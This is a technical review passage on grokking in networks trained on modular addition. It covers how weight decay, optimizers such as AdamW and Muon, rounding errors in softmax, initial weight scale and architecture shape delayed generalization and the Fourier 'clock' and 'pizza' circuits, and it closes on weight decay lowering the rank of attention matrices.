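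Four other networks, trained from different random seeds, used the same algorithm with different frequencies. Weight decay may also explain why two of the main network's four attention heads seem to do little except make the embeddings larger. Nanda and colleagues speculate that this compensates for weight decay, which keeps the embedding matrix small. If so, that part of the circuit is a training artifact.

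### Three phases of training

Accuracy on unseen pairs does not reflect the circuit until late in training, so Nanda and colleagues used two progress measures that start to change much earlier. Both measures separate the frequencies that the final network uses from the rest of the network's output.

- **Restricted loss** keeps only those frequencies. It falls as the Fourier circuit starts to work.
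- **Excluded loss** removes those frequencies and measures the loss on the training pairs. Memorized answers don't depend on a handful of frequencies, so this loss is low in a network that memorizes and rises when the network comes to rely on the Fourier circuit.

In the main network, these measures divide training into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
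|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Low | High | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The sum of the squared weights falls smoothly during circuit formation and sharply during cleanup. The sudden jump in test performance comes well after the circuit has begun to form. Even before the jump, keeping only the circuit's frequencies improves the network's performance on unseen pairs, so leftover memorization must be interfering with its answers.

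Memorization weakens during circuit formation as well as cleanup, so the phases are less distinct than their names suggest. Excluded loss rises while the circuit forms, which means the rest of the network is already getting worse at the training pairs.

### Reducing or removing weight decay

The networks generalized after about 3,000 epochs with a weight decay of 3, after 5,000 to 10,000 epochs with a weight decay of 1, and after about 20,000 epochs with a weight decay of 0.3. (The paper's text swaps the epoch counts for 3 and 0.3, but this must be a slip, because the same sentence describes stronger decay as faster and the plots agree.) With no weight decay, the network didn't generalize during training, and its excluded loss never rose.

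Weight decay made little visible difference when data were plentiful. With a modulus of 401, networks trained on 30% of the pairs generalized immediately at every weight decay from 0.3 to 8. With a modulus of 53, they never generalized at a weight decay of 1 but did at 5.

### Why weight decay favors the general solution

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma et al., 2023) distinguishes two ways a network can answer the training examples, memorizing them and computing the sum. Once all the training answers are right, the network can still lower its loss by raising the logit (the score before conversion to a probability) of each right answer, which makes it more confident. Larger weights give larger logits, but weight decay pushes the weights down. Weight decay therefore favors whichever circuit gets the same logits from smaller weights, which Varma et al. call more efficient.

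To make this precise, let G be the generalizing circuit and M the memorizing one. Scale both so that at strength 1 they add 1 to the logit of every right answer in the training data, and write P_G and P_M for the norms of the weights they need to do this. At strengths w_G and w_M the logit is w_G + w_M. In a network with κ layers, doubling all the weights multiplies the output by about 2^κ, so a circuit of strength w needs weights of norm w^(1/κ)P. Training then minimizes

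cross-entropy(w_G + w_M) + (α/2)[(w_G^(1/κ) P_G)² + (w_M^(1/κ) P_M)²]

where the cross-entropy is the usual prediction loss and α is the strength of the decay. The first term depends only on the sum of the strengths, so moving strength from one circuit to the other changes only the penalty. Varma and colleagues proved that if κ is at least 2, the best solution gives all the strength to the more efficient circuit. If κ is below 2, both circuits survive, but the more efficient one is stronger.

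The cost of memorizing should grow with the training set, because every new example is one more thing to store. The generalizing circuit already gets new examples right, so its cost should stay the same. Suppose that κ is 2, which makes the penalty proportional to wP². Suppose also that P_G² is 30 and that P_M² is 0.02 for each training example. These numbers are invented. Reaching a logit of 10 then takes the following sums of squared weights:

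| Training examples | Generalizing circuit | Memorizing circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 | 200 |
| 1,500 | 300 | 300 |
| 3,000 | 300 | 600 |

In this example, the critical dataset size is 1,500. Weight decay favors memorization on datasets smaller than this and the general solution on larger ones. Stronger decay increases the penalty on both circuits by the same factor, so it should speed up the switch from one to the other without changing the critical size.

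For generalization to come late, the generalizing circuit must be both more efficient than the memorizing circuit and slower to learn. Varma and colleagues tested this in a simulation with ready-made versions of the two circuits, whose strengths gradient descent could adjust. When the generalizing circuit was more efficient but slower to learn, test loss fell late, as in grokking. When both circuits were equally fast to learn, test loss fell without a delay, and when the generalizing circuit was less efficient, test loss never fell.

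The theory treats weight decay as an L2 penalty, but the experiments use AdamW, and the two are not equivalent under AdamW. The formula for the strengths is therefore only a rough guide to real networks. The qualitative prediction that there is a critical dataset size is easier to test.

### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

Varma and colleagues first measured how large the weights had to be for each circuit to reach the same logits. They trained some networks on random answers, so that they could only memorize, and others on large parts of the table for addition modulo 113, so that they used almost only the Fourier circuit. As the theory predicts, the memorizing networks needed larger weights when they had more training examples, and the generalizing networks did not. But the weight size needed varied a lot between random seeds, and some memorizing networks needed smaller weights than the generalizing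 ones.

The theory also makes a more surprising prediction, that grokking should be reversible. If a network that has learned the general solution continues training on a set smaller than the critical size, memorization should return because it now requires a smaller weight norm. Varma and colleagues trained networks on the whole table and then continued on a small random part of it. When that part was small enough, accuracy on the other pairs fell from 100% to nearly zero while training accuracy stayed perfect, which they called ungrokking. The drop happened at nearly the same dataset size whatever the weight decay, as the theory predicts, and most of the other arithmetic tasks they tried gave the same result.

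This is the best evidence for the efficiency account. The smaller training set contains no new examples and no wrong answers, so a network that kept its general solution would still answer every training example correctly. It is hard to explain why training would move the network away from that solution unless memorizing the examples now required smaller weights.

Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient, so a network might end up with a mixture of both. Varma and colleagues looked for this "semi-grokking" in 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training examples. At least six ended with intermediate test accuracy long after fitting their training data, 83% in one case. Others stayed at an intermediate level for millions of epochs before generalizing fully. The theory allows semi-grokking but doesn't require it, so these runs are weaker evidence for the theory than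 ungrokking is.

Varma and colleagues concede that a single critical dataset size is an oversimplification. Networks that started from the general solution kept about 70% accuracy with 800 to 1,000 examples, but one that started from random weights needed around 2,000 to reach that level. The starting weights therefore affect which solution the network ends up with, so efficiency can't be the only factor.

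The networks for addition modulo 53 are also hard to explain with the efficiency theory. Nanda and colleagues suggest that memorizing such a small table takes so little weight that only strong decay makes the general solution preferable. But according to the efficiency theory, the strength of the decay can't change which circuit is more efficient. Both explanations could fit the results if a weight decay of 1 would eventually have produced generalization but the runs were too short.

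### How the delay depends on weight decay

A simple calculation gives a first estimate of the delay. Suppose the memorizing solution has weights of norm N_mem, the general solution has a smaller norm N_gen, and weight decay alone moves the network from one to the other. Each step multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ the weight decay, so the number of steps is about

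t ≈ (1 / ηλ) · ln(N_mem / N_gen)

With a learning rate η of 0.001, a weight decay λ of 1 and a norm that has to fall by a factor of 4, weight decay alone would take about 1,390 steps. Halving either η or λ doubles this estimate. The real delay can be much longer because the gradient of the loss also acts on the weights. In the main network of Nanda and colleagues, which had the same η and λ, about 8,000 epochs passed between memorization and the sudden drop in test loss.

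Experiments closely match the predicted scaling. In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) derived a law of this form by assuming that the network behaves almost linearly once it has fitted its training data. They tested it in 293 runs. When they varied weight decay, a fit with the delay inversely proportional to it explained 97% of the variation in the delay, and the equivalent fit for learning rate explained 92%. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) reports that the delay in one-layer transformers scaled as weight decay to the power −1.02, with 12 seeds per setting. Earlier theory, which *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) summarizes, gives a similar formula in which the logarithm contains the scale of the initial weights.

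*Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (Kim, 2026) extended the formula to include momentum. After a network has fitted its training data, some changes to its weights affect its answers to new inputs but none of its training answers. The training loss is flat in these directions, so only weight decay moves the weights along them. If the decay is an L2 penalty under SGD with momentum β, the momentum accumulates the penalty's gradient over about 1/(1 − β) steps, and the delay becomes proportional to (1 − β)/(ηλ). Kim tested this on addition modulo 17 with 27 combinations of settings. Among the runs that generalized before training ended, the delay was proportional to (1 − β)/(ηλ) raised to the power 1.01, close to the predicted 1, although all the runs used the same random seed.

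Decoupled weight decay bypasses momentum, so it should act more slowly than an L2 penalty of the same nominal strength. Kim found that it was about 20 times slower in a linear model with a momentum coefficient β of 0.95, but did not test the difference in a nonlinear network or analyze Adam.

Kim's results also qualify another finding by Truong and colleagues, that networks trained with SGD never grokked at settings where networks trained with AdamW reliably did. Settings that suit one optimizer can easily be unsuitable for the other, and Kim's networks did grok under SGD with momentum.

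According to *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025), increasing weight decay shortens the delay before grokking only until the decay becomes too strong for the network to fit its training data. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) likewise finds that weight decay is the dominant influence on grokking but that only a narrow range of values works well.

All these formulas treat the falling norm of the weights as the cause of the delay's end. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, tested this by intervening on the norm. They first trained small networks on addition modulo 59 in the usual way and found that they generalized when the norm had fallen to about 55. Then they trained new networks from the same starting points, but after memorization they rescaled all the weight matrices at every step to hold the norm at a chosen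 value:

| Norm, relative to the usual value at generalization | Median steps until generalization |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 |
| 1.00 | 4,077 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 |
| 1.30 | 27,925 |

The networks generalized at every norm, so the norm doesn't have to cross a threshold. But with a norm 30% above the usual value, they took almost seven times as long to generalize. None of the networks in the last row generalized within 20,000 steps, so a researcher who had stopped there would have concluded that large weights prevent grokking. Similarly, networks that fail to generalize within 40,000 epochs without weight decay might only need much more time.

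Controlling the norm had a much weaker effect in a transformer with LayerNorm, changing the delay by at most a factor of about two. Normalization cancels the scale of the weights that come before it, so their total norm has little bearing on what the network computes. Language models use normalization throughout, so the stronger effect seen without LayerNorm probably doesn't carry over to them directly.

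### Does weight decay build the circuit or remove its rival?

Weight decay could drive grokking by causing the Fourier circuit to form, or by removing the memorizing circuit so that an existing Fourier circuit determines the answers. Nanda and colleagues propose that it does both.

There is good evidence that weight decay removes memorization. In the main network, the squared weights dropped sharply just as the last of the memorization disappeared. Without weight decay, excluded loss stayed low, which means the network kept its memorized answers and could still answer the training pairs without the Fourier frequencies. Ungrokking adds evidence that which circuit survives depends on how large its weights need to be.

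The evidence on whether the Fourier circuit forms without weight decay is less direct. Nanda and colleagues take the low excluded loss without weight decay as a sign that the circuit never formed. But excluded loss would also have stayed low if the circuit had formed alongside an intact memorizing circuit. Restricted loss would be a better measure, but for this run they plotted only training, test and excluded loss, from a single seed.

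Two recent papers give better support. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) concludes from two-layer networks that weight decay acts as a threshold for whether the Fourier structure forms. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) shows that weight decay affects the circuit's layout. In networks trained on addition modulo 31 by Adam with an L2 penalty, the circuit concentrated in a subset of the neurons during the delay, at the same time as the general solution appeared. Rescaling the penalty separately for each neuron spread the circuit almost evenly and reduced the number of nearly unused neurons from 92 to none. Rescaling the gradient by the same factor as the penalty left the circuit unchanged, so under Adam the layout depends on the balance between penalty and gradient. This is good evidence that weight decay shapes the circuit as it forms, but not that the circuit needs weight decay to form.

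The experiment with fixed norms suggests that the limit on the size of the weights may matter more than the shrinking. Weight decay shrinks all the weight matrices by the same fraction, and the rescaling nearly cancels this, yet the networks still generalized. With a fixed norm, a network that already fits its training data can lower its loss further only by getting larger logits from the same amount of weight, which again favors the more efficient circuit. Truong and colleagues observed that Fourier structure appears in the embeddings while the norm is falling, but they note that this timing doesn't show that one causes the other.

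Weight decay therefore probably speeds up the formation of the circuit as well as removing the memorized answers. A general solution can form without it on at least some tasks, since the original division network generalized with no weight decay. Switching weight decay off at around epoch 9,400, when the circuit has formed but test loss is still high, would directly separate the two effects in modular addition. If weight decay removes the memorized answers, test loss should then stay high for much longer.

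## Grokking without weight decay, and whether the algorithm changes

Weight decay speeds up grokking in most experiments, but the best-known run by Power and colleagues used none. Later experiments without it have had mixed results. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, none of the five networks trained with Adam and no weight decay generalized on addition modulo 31 within 15,000 epochs. *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) used AdamW to train transformers on modular addition and multiplication at the same time. They took about 13,000 steps to generalize at a weight decay of 1 and about 98,000 at 0.1, but never generalized at 0. But in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), 20% of very small networks grokked addition modulo 10 without weight decay, compared with 90% at a weight decay of 0.1 and none at 1.

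Networks can grok without weight decay, but less reliably. Rounding errors in the loss cause some of the failures and some of the successes.

### Slingshots and rounding errors

Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022), in *The Slingshot Mechanism*, trained a two-layer transformer on modular division with Adam and no weight decay. The model fitted the training data by about step 300 but began to generalize only after 100,000 steps. After fitting the data, it went through repeated cycles. In each one, the last layer's weights grew rapidly while the loss stayed near zero. Then the loss spiked, the weights stopped growing and the network's internal features changed quickly. Thilak and colleagues called these cycles slingshots. Test accuracy typically jumped when one occurred.

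The slingshots seemed to be replacing weight decay. When Thilak and colleagues raised Adam's ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵, the slingshots disappeared, and the network still hadn't generalized after 500,000 steps. They saw no slingshots with SGD.

Later work traced the spikes to the way computers calculate the loss. Let m be the margin by which the right answer's logit exceeds the others combined. The softmax function gives the right answer a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and the gradient for its logit is this probability minus 1:

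1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ) − 1 = −e⁻ᵐ/(1 + e⁻ᵐ)

At a margin of 17, e⁻ᵐ is about 0.00000004. 32-bit arithmetic rounds 1.00000004 to 1, so the computed probability of the correct answer is exactly 1 and its gradient is 0. The gradients for the wrong answers stay nonzero, because 32-bit arithmetic can represent a number that small when it isn't added to 1.

*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* introduced the name "softmax collapse" for this error and argued that it prevents grokking. The experiments used a feed-forward network trained on 40% of the pairs for addition modulo 113, without regularization. With the ordinary softmax, test accuracy stayed at chance. The researchers then replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows much more slowly:

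s(x) = x + 1 for x ≥ 0
s(x) = 1/(1 − x) for x < 0

With this change, called StableMax, the network grokked without weight decay, even though its weight norm rose substantially. This is strong evidence that grokking requires neither weight decay nor a falling norm. It is weaker evidence that rounding was the only obstacle, since StableMax also changes the shape of the loss. Computing the softmax with 64-bit numbers postponed the collapse and helped on larger training sets, but it didn't produce grokking when only 40% of the data was used for training.

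The margins grow so large because larger logits keep lowering the loss even after the network has fitted its training data, and there is no weight decay to limit their growth. Scaling all the logits together doesn't change the predictions. When the researchers removed the part of the gradient that only does this scaling, networks generalized without the usual delay.

Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) explained in *Grokking or Glitching?* how the rounding error leads to slingshots. The gradients for all possible answers should add up to zero, but they no longer do once the right answer's gradient has vanished. The imbalance pushes the average of the last layer's weights and the average of the features in opposite directions. Each makes the other grow, so both grow exponentially. Eventually the margin shrinks on some examples and the missing gradient returns. By then Adam's running average of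 squared gradients is tiny, so dividing by its square root produces a very large step. In one network, typical updates to the last layer jumped from about 0.00001 to 0.0004.

Computing only the loss in 64-bit precision removed the spikes, which is good evidence for this account. Adam's separate scaling of each weight doesn't seem essential to the spikes. When Liu and colleagues switched to plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 100,000 after the loss had reached zero, a spike occurred at about the same time as with Adam, although the network never recovered from it.

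*A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) keeps the usual loss but computes the gradient with the right-hand side of the formula above, which doesn't lose the small number. This also removed the slingshots. On addition modulo 31 with a weight decay of 1, test accuracy was 94.3% with the usual gradient computation, 97.3% with StableMax and 100% with the corrected gradient. In a network without weight decay or normalization, trained on a² + b² modulo 97, a single slingshot cut test accuracy from 61% to 23%. With the corrected gradient, accuracy kept rising, to 85%.

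Slingshots can therefore also do damage, but Barron and colleagues suggest that they help in networks that have LayerNorm before the output and no weight decay. A spike makes the weights larger. LayerNorm mostly cancels this change, but later steps are then smaller relative to the weights, which has much the same effect as lowering the learning rate. Weight decay serves the same purpose better, since Thilak and colleagues found that it gave similar generalization much sooner and without the instability.

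Rounding probably doesn't explain why the network that Nanda and colleagues trained without weight decay failed to generalize within 40,000 epochs. According to Barron and colleagues, that study already used 64-bit precision for the loss, where rounding becomes a problem only at a margin of about 36.7.

### Large initial weights and lazy training

The size of the initial weights also affects the delay. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) argued in *Omnigrok* that networks can fit their training data at almost any sufficiently large weight norm but generalize well only within a narrower range. A network that starts above this range fits the training data first, and its weight norm then has to shrink before it generalizes well.

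In one experiment, researchers used Adam to train a small network to imitate another from 100 examples. When they doubled the initial weights, the network did not generalize within 100,000 steps without weight decay, but it generalized late with a weight decay of 0.03 and sooner with 1. When they halved the initial weights, it generalized quickly at every weight decay they tried, including zero.

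Larger initial weights also produced delayed generalization on handwritten digits, movie reviews and molecules. The molecule experiment is the most relevant here because it used no weight decay. With initial weights three times the usual size and 200 training examples, its test loss dropped sharply at around 10,000 steps. In a transformer learning addition modulo 113, starting with smaller weights and holding their norm fixed almost eliminated the delay.

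Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, offered a more general explanation. In lazy training, the weights move so little that the network f is approximately linear in them:

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀)

Here x is the input, w₀ the initial weights and ∇f the gradient with respect to the weights. In lazy training, the network keeps its random initial features and only learns how to combine them, while in rich training the features change too. On this account, grokking happens when a network first fits its training data lazily and only later learns features that generalize.

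This requires a training set of intermediate size. If the target is a quadratic function of D inputs, a lazy network needs on the order of D² examples to learn it, but a network that learns features can do so with a number proportional to D. With a training set between these sizes, the network can generalize only after it leaves the lazy regime.

Kumar and colleagues controlled laziness by multiplying the network's output by a constant. If the constant is 100, changing the unscaled output by 0.1 changes the final output by 10, so the weights hardly need to move. Large initial weights have a similar effect, which would explain the *Omnigrok* results. When Kumar and colleagues reduced the constant to 0.15 in the transformer from Nanda and colleagues' study and kept AdamW as the optimizer, the delay nearly vanished.

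They also produced grokking without weight decay or Adam. A network with 100 hidden units learned addition modulo 23 from 90% of the pairs, using plain gradient descent and a squared-error loss. It generalized late, and its weight norm rose throughout. Squared error doesn't use softmax, so softmax collapse can't occur. Truong and colleagues cite similar reports from image and text classification. These results rule out a falling norm as a general explanation of grokking, although a falling norm can still set the delay in particular networks.

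Weight decay may matter more for keeping a general solution than for finding one. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026), a feed-forward network without weight decay grokked and later lost its ability to generalize as its weights kept growing. With a weight decay of only 0.01, test accuracy stayed stable.

### Muon and the speed of grokking

Three studies compared how fast networks grok with Muon and AdamW, measuring the time until test accuracy reached 95%. *Muon Optimizer Accelerates Grokking* (Tveit, Remseth and Skogvold, 2025) averaged results over several tasks, several softmax variants and many random seeds. *The Active Ingredient in Muon's Grokking* (Wang, 2026) used one-layer transformers and five seeds per setting. *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation-Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers* (Janati, El Maghraoui and Belfatmi, 2026) also used five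 seeds, with 30% of the pairs for training.

| Study | Task | Muon | AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tveit and colleagues | Mostly arithmetic modulo 97 | 103 epochs | 153 epochs |
| Wang | Addition modulo 97 | 1,856 steps | 2,372 steps |
| Wang | Multiplication modulo 97 | 1,850 steps | 2,250 steps |
| Wang | Subtraction modulo 97 | 8,925 steps | 5,850 steps |
| Janati and colleagues | Addition modulo 113 | 5,400 steps | 8,300 steps |

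Muon was usually faster, but the size of its advantage depends on the tuning. Wang's gap on addition closed when the learning rate was three times higher. Janati and colleagues chose the fastest AdamW setting that kept its accuracy after grokking, but every Muon setting was unstable, so for Muon they chose the fastest one overall. In their initial sweep, the fastest Muon setting took 5,400 steps and the fastest AdamW setting took 6,300, a much smaller gap. Muon's timing was still more consistent, varying by 100 steps across seeds compared with 7,700 for AdamW.

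Regularization is hard to equalize between optimizers. Tveit and colleagues gave both optimizers equivalent weight decay and also used dropout, but they don't report learning rates, which help determine how much the weights shrink per step. Comparing weight decay coefficients alone can be misleading. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, the best coefficient was 5 for a transformer trained with AdamW and 0.001 for a feed-forward network trained with SGD, a 5,000-fold difference. After multiplying by the learning rates, the shrinkage per step differs only about 170-fold. Janati and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.1 for the matrices trained with Muon and 3 for AdamW, but with their learning rates, both settings shrink the weights by 0.3% per step.

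Muon's update makes the gradient matrix orthogonal and then rescales the result according to the matrix's shape. Wang also tested these two parts separately. On addition, orthogonalization alone took 1,744 steps and rescaling alone took 3,088, so the speedup comes from orthogonalization. Wang blames the rescaling for Muon's slowness on subtraction, but without it Muon still took 6,230 steps, slightly more than AdamW, so rescaling can't be the full explanation.

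The instability that Janati and colleagues saw comes largely from the same rounding problem. In the five runs they examined at the step where accuracy collapsed, the damage came from the update to the output matrix, which AdamW trains even in a "Muon" run. The features were still good, since a new linear classifier fitted to them using only training examples got at least 98% of the test pairs right. Correcting the loss calculation prevented collapse in all five runs through step 100,000, while cutting Muon's learning rate tenfold prevented it in none. But rounding isn't the only cause. In four networks with normalization, updates to the embeddings made accuracy collapse even with the corrected loss.

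A fall in test accuracy therefore doesn't show that a network has lost its circuit. In the five runs without normalization, most of what the network had learned was intact, and only the last step of the computation had failed.

### The clock and the pizza

Two networks can reach the same accuracy at the same speed using different algorithms. The Fourier circuit that Nanda and colleagues found places each number on a circle and adds the angles of the two inputs by multiplying their sines and cosines. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu et al., 2023) calls this the clock algorithm and shows that some networks use a different one.

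The "pizza" algorithm also places the numbers on a circle, but it averages the two points instead of adding their angles. In the earlier example, 3 + 6 modulo 7, 3 and 6 are at 154.3 and 308.6 degrees, and the point halfway between them lies inside the circle in the direction of 231.4 degrees. For 1 + 1, which has the same answer, the halfway point is in the opposite direction, at 51.4 degrees. Doubling either angle gives 102.9 degrees (after subtracting a full turn from the first), the position of 2. The halfway points for all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the center, and the regions around these lines look like slices of a pizza.

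With w as the angle between neighboring numbers, the two algorithms give a candidate answer c these scores:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the halfway point's distance from the center. It equals 1 for 1 + 1 but only 0.22 for 3 + 6, because 3 and 6 are nearly opposite each other on the circle. A pizza network is therefore less confident about some pairs than others and needs more frequencies to compensate. At twice the frequency, for example, the factor for 3 + 6 is 0.90.

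The clock algorithm has to multiply functions of the two inputs, which attention can do. The pizza algorithm only needs an operation like taking an absolute value, which neurons can do easily. Zhong and colleagues compared a standard one-layer transformer with one whose attention weights were constant, both trained on addition modulo 59. The standard transformer learned the clock algorithm. In the constant-attention transformer, they isolated each circle's contribution and found that the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the logits, compared with 75% for the clock formula. When they kept only three circles, the clock network still got every answer right, but the pizza network's accuracy fell to 91.4%.

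Zhong and colleagues then varied the strength of attention between these two extremes. Networks switched sharply from pizza to clock as attention became stronger, and wider networks needed stronger attention to switch. Both factors are architectural, so the choice between clock and pizza isn't a training artifact in these experiments, although they also mention that initialization can change the algorithm. They found other solutions too, including some with embeddings that don't form circles.

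Weight decay may affect the details of the pizza algorithm. Zhong and colleagues found extra circles that would help with nearly opposite pairs but contributed little to the final answers. They conjecture that the network built these circles early in training and that weight decay later made them mostly irrelevant.

An experiment on a different task gives more direct evidence that weight decay can change a circuit with little effect on performance. *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (2026) took a model that had grokked a task about nested brackets and continued training it without weight decay. Accuracy fell by only 0.009, but attention became less uniform, and the model moved from general counting toward patterns tied to particular positions.

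### Different circuits or different descriptions?

The clock and pizza algorithms may be more similar than they look. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both as approximate versions of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which can be used to identify a number from its remainders. For example, 17 is the only number from 0 to 34 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5 and 3 when divided by 7. Either remainder alone would leave several evenly spaced candidates.

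In a network, each frequency gives one approximate list of candidate answers. At frequency 15 with a modulus of 59, adding 4 to a number moves its point once around the circle and about 6 degrees further. A neuron that responds strongly to some number therefore also responds strongly to the numbers 4 above and 4 below it. Another frequency produces a different spacing, and the right answer is the candidate on every list. The paper finds this pattern in both clock and pizza transformers.

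This description is more general but leaves out how a network combines its two inputs. Working out which sums produce the least confident outputs still requires knowing whether the network uses clock or pizza. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) is more detailed and studies how the neurons carry out the angle-doubling step, which Zhong and colleagues had checked only by running every input.

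A similar disagreement arose over other groups. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two elements into a third, such as the rearrangements of five objects, where doing one after another gives a third. Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda proposed in 2023 that networks learn such rules by assigning each element a matrix, so that multiplying two elements' matrices gives the matrix for their combination. For modular addition, these matrices are rotations, which gives the clock algorithm. Chughtai and his coauthors found mixed evidence for universality, the hypothesis that different networks learn the same features and circuits. All the networks used matrices from the same family, but each network's choice of matrices and the order in which it learned them seemed arbitrary.

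Dashiell Stander and colleagues then studied networks that had learned to combine permutations of five and six objects, and described a different algorithm. In their account, neurons sort the permutations into cosets, which are equal-sized blocks defined by a subgroup. Wilson Wu and colleagues (2024) found structure that both earlier accounts had missed, and partly reconciled the two. So when two papers report different algorithms, the networks may differ, or the researchers may have described similar networks differently. Comparing optimizers therefore requires applying the same analysis to all the networks.

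### Why Fourier features appear, and whether Muon changes them

Depen Morwani and colleagues (2023) gave a mathematical reason to expect Fourier features. They looked for the network with the largest margin between the scores of the right answer and the highest-scoring wrong answer, for a given size of the weights. For a network with one hidden layer and a squaring activation function, they proved that every neuron in the maximum-margin solution uses a single frequency, and that the network as a whole uses all the frequencies.

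A clock network that uses more frequencies has a wider margin, even if it has to divide a fixed total strength of 1 equally among them. In the example modulo 7, the right answer's margin over the closest wrong answer is 0.38 with one frequency, 0.80 with two and 1.17 with all three.

This argument makes Fourier features look like a property of the task, since training often increases the margin even without weight decay, but it doesn't show what AdamW will do in a transformer. The proof uses a different measure of weight size from ordinary weight decay, and the main network in Nanda and colleagues' study used only five of its 56 possible frequencies.

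Andrey Gromov reported in 2023 that two-layer networks trained by plain gradient descent, without regularization, learn the same kind of periodic features as networks trained with AdamW. Kumar and colleagues note that their results on modular addition agree with his. This is the best evidence that periodic features depend on neither Adam nor weight decay.

Muon may change how many frequencies a network uses. Wang measured how evenly the embeddings spread their power over the frequencies, using a score that equals 1 if one frequency has all the power and 1/n if n frequencies share it equally. The score was 0.085 with AdamW and 0.022 with Muon, equivalent to about 12 and 45 equally strong frequencies. The embeddings changed by about the same amount in both cases, so the lower score with Muon isn't explained by embeddings that stayed close to their random starting values. AdamW trained the embeddings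 in both cases, so the difference must come indirectly from how Muon trained the other matrices.

Muon's even spread could mean that the network has no clean Fourier circuit, or that it has one using nearly every frequency, as the margin argument predicts. Wang calls the score a coarse proxy, and it can't distinguish these possibilities. Looking at individual neurons could distinguish them, because in a circuit that uses nearly every frequency, each neuron would still respond mainly to one.

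A common test with Fourier filters wouldn't be enough to identify the algorithm. Janati and colleagues kept only the components that depend on a + b, and their Muon-trained networks remained perfectly accurate. But they proved that this filter is the same as averaging over all pairs with the same sum, so a lookup table that had memorized the training pairs would also pass the test, as long as every sum appeared among them. Restricted loss uses a narrower version of the same filter, so the case for the Fourier circuit in AdamW-trained networks depends heavily on the periodic structure that Nanda and colleagues found directly in the weights.

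### Which parts hold across training settings

Periodic features are the most robust finding in the modular-addition work. They appear with and without weight decay, under AdamW and plain gradient descent, and in both clock and pizza networks. They probably also appear under Muon, but confirming this requires the neuron-level check.

Delayed generalization is much less robust. It can disappear with more training data, a smaller output scale, smaller initial weights or a different encoding of the numbers. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* reports that training and test accuracy rose together without any regularization when each number was given a random 14-digit binary code instead of its own separate input. The delay is therefore largely a consequence of the setup, and its length is a training artifact wherever optimizer settings change it without changing the final accuracy.

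The frequencies a network uses vary with the random seed, and their number may depend on the optimizer if Wang's result holds up.

The rule for combining the inputs depends mainly on the architecture, but the experiments that established this were not designed to detect an effect of the optimizer. Such an effect would be easiest to detect near the attention strength where networks switch between the clock and pizza algorithms, because even a slight bias from AdamW, SGD or Muon toward one algorithm could change which one a network learns there.

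## How weight decay, dropout and sparsity penalties change features and circuits

In modular addition, researchers can ask whether weight decay favors a Fourier circuit or a memorized table because they know both solutions. Nobody has a similar list of the solutions a language model could learn, so most work on regularization outside grokking studies smaller-scale structure, such as the matrices inside an attention head or the number of features that share a set of dimensions.

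### Weight decay and the rank of attention matrices

With query matrix W_Q and key matrix W_K, an attention head scores a token with vector y against an earlier token with vector x as

score = (W_K x)ᵀ(W_Q y) = xᵀMy, where M = W_KᵀW_Q

An attention head's scores depend on its query and key matrices only through their product M, but weight decay shrinks the two matrices separately. Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, showed that this lowers the rank of M, the number of independent directions along which the head compares tokens.

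A single direction is enough to see why. Suppose M has one singular value, s. The key matrix carries that direction with strength a and the query matrix carries it with strength b, so ab = s. An L2 penalty on both matrices then costs

(λ/2)(a² + b²) = λs + (λ/2)(a − b)²

The penalty for a given s is smallest when a and b are equal, where it is λs. With several directions, the minimum penalty is λ times the nuclear norm of M, which is the sum of its singular values. If the network stored M as a single matrix, the penalty for each direction would be (λ/2)s² instead.

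This difference decides what happens to weak directions. The slope of λs is always λ, so the penalty pulls a weak direction toward zero as hard as a strong one. The slope of (λ/2)s² is λs, which fades as s shrinks. For example, suppose the data favor a singular value t and the loss is ½(s − t)². The best s is then t − λ with two matrices (or zero, if t is smaller than λ) and t/(1 + λ) with one. With λ at 0.4:

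| Value favored by the data | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two multiplied matrices | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| One matrix | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.71 |

The product of two matrices has rank 3, while the single matrix has rank 5. Kobayashi and colleagues trained a pair of 5 × 5 matrices by gradient descent and confirmed that the singular values of their product fall linearly to zero as the weight decay strength λ grows.

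Weight decay also makes a and b about equal, as the argument requires. The loss depends only on ab, so its gradient changes a² and b² at the same rate. The gap a² − b² therefore changes only because of the penalty, and with very small steps it shrinks like e^(−2λt), where t is now training time. The pressure on rank starts long before training ends. The proof for AdamW relies on simplifying assumptions, but the gap also closed in a small transformer trained with AdamW, and closed sooner with stronger decay.

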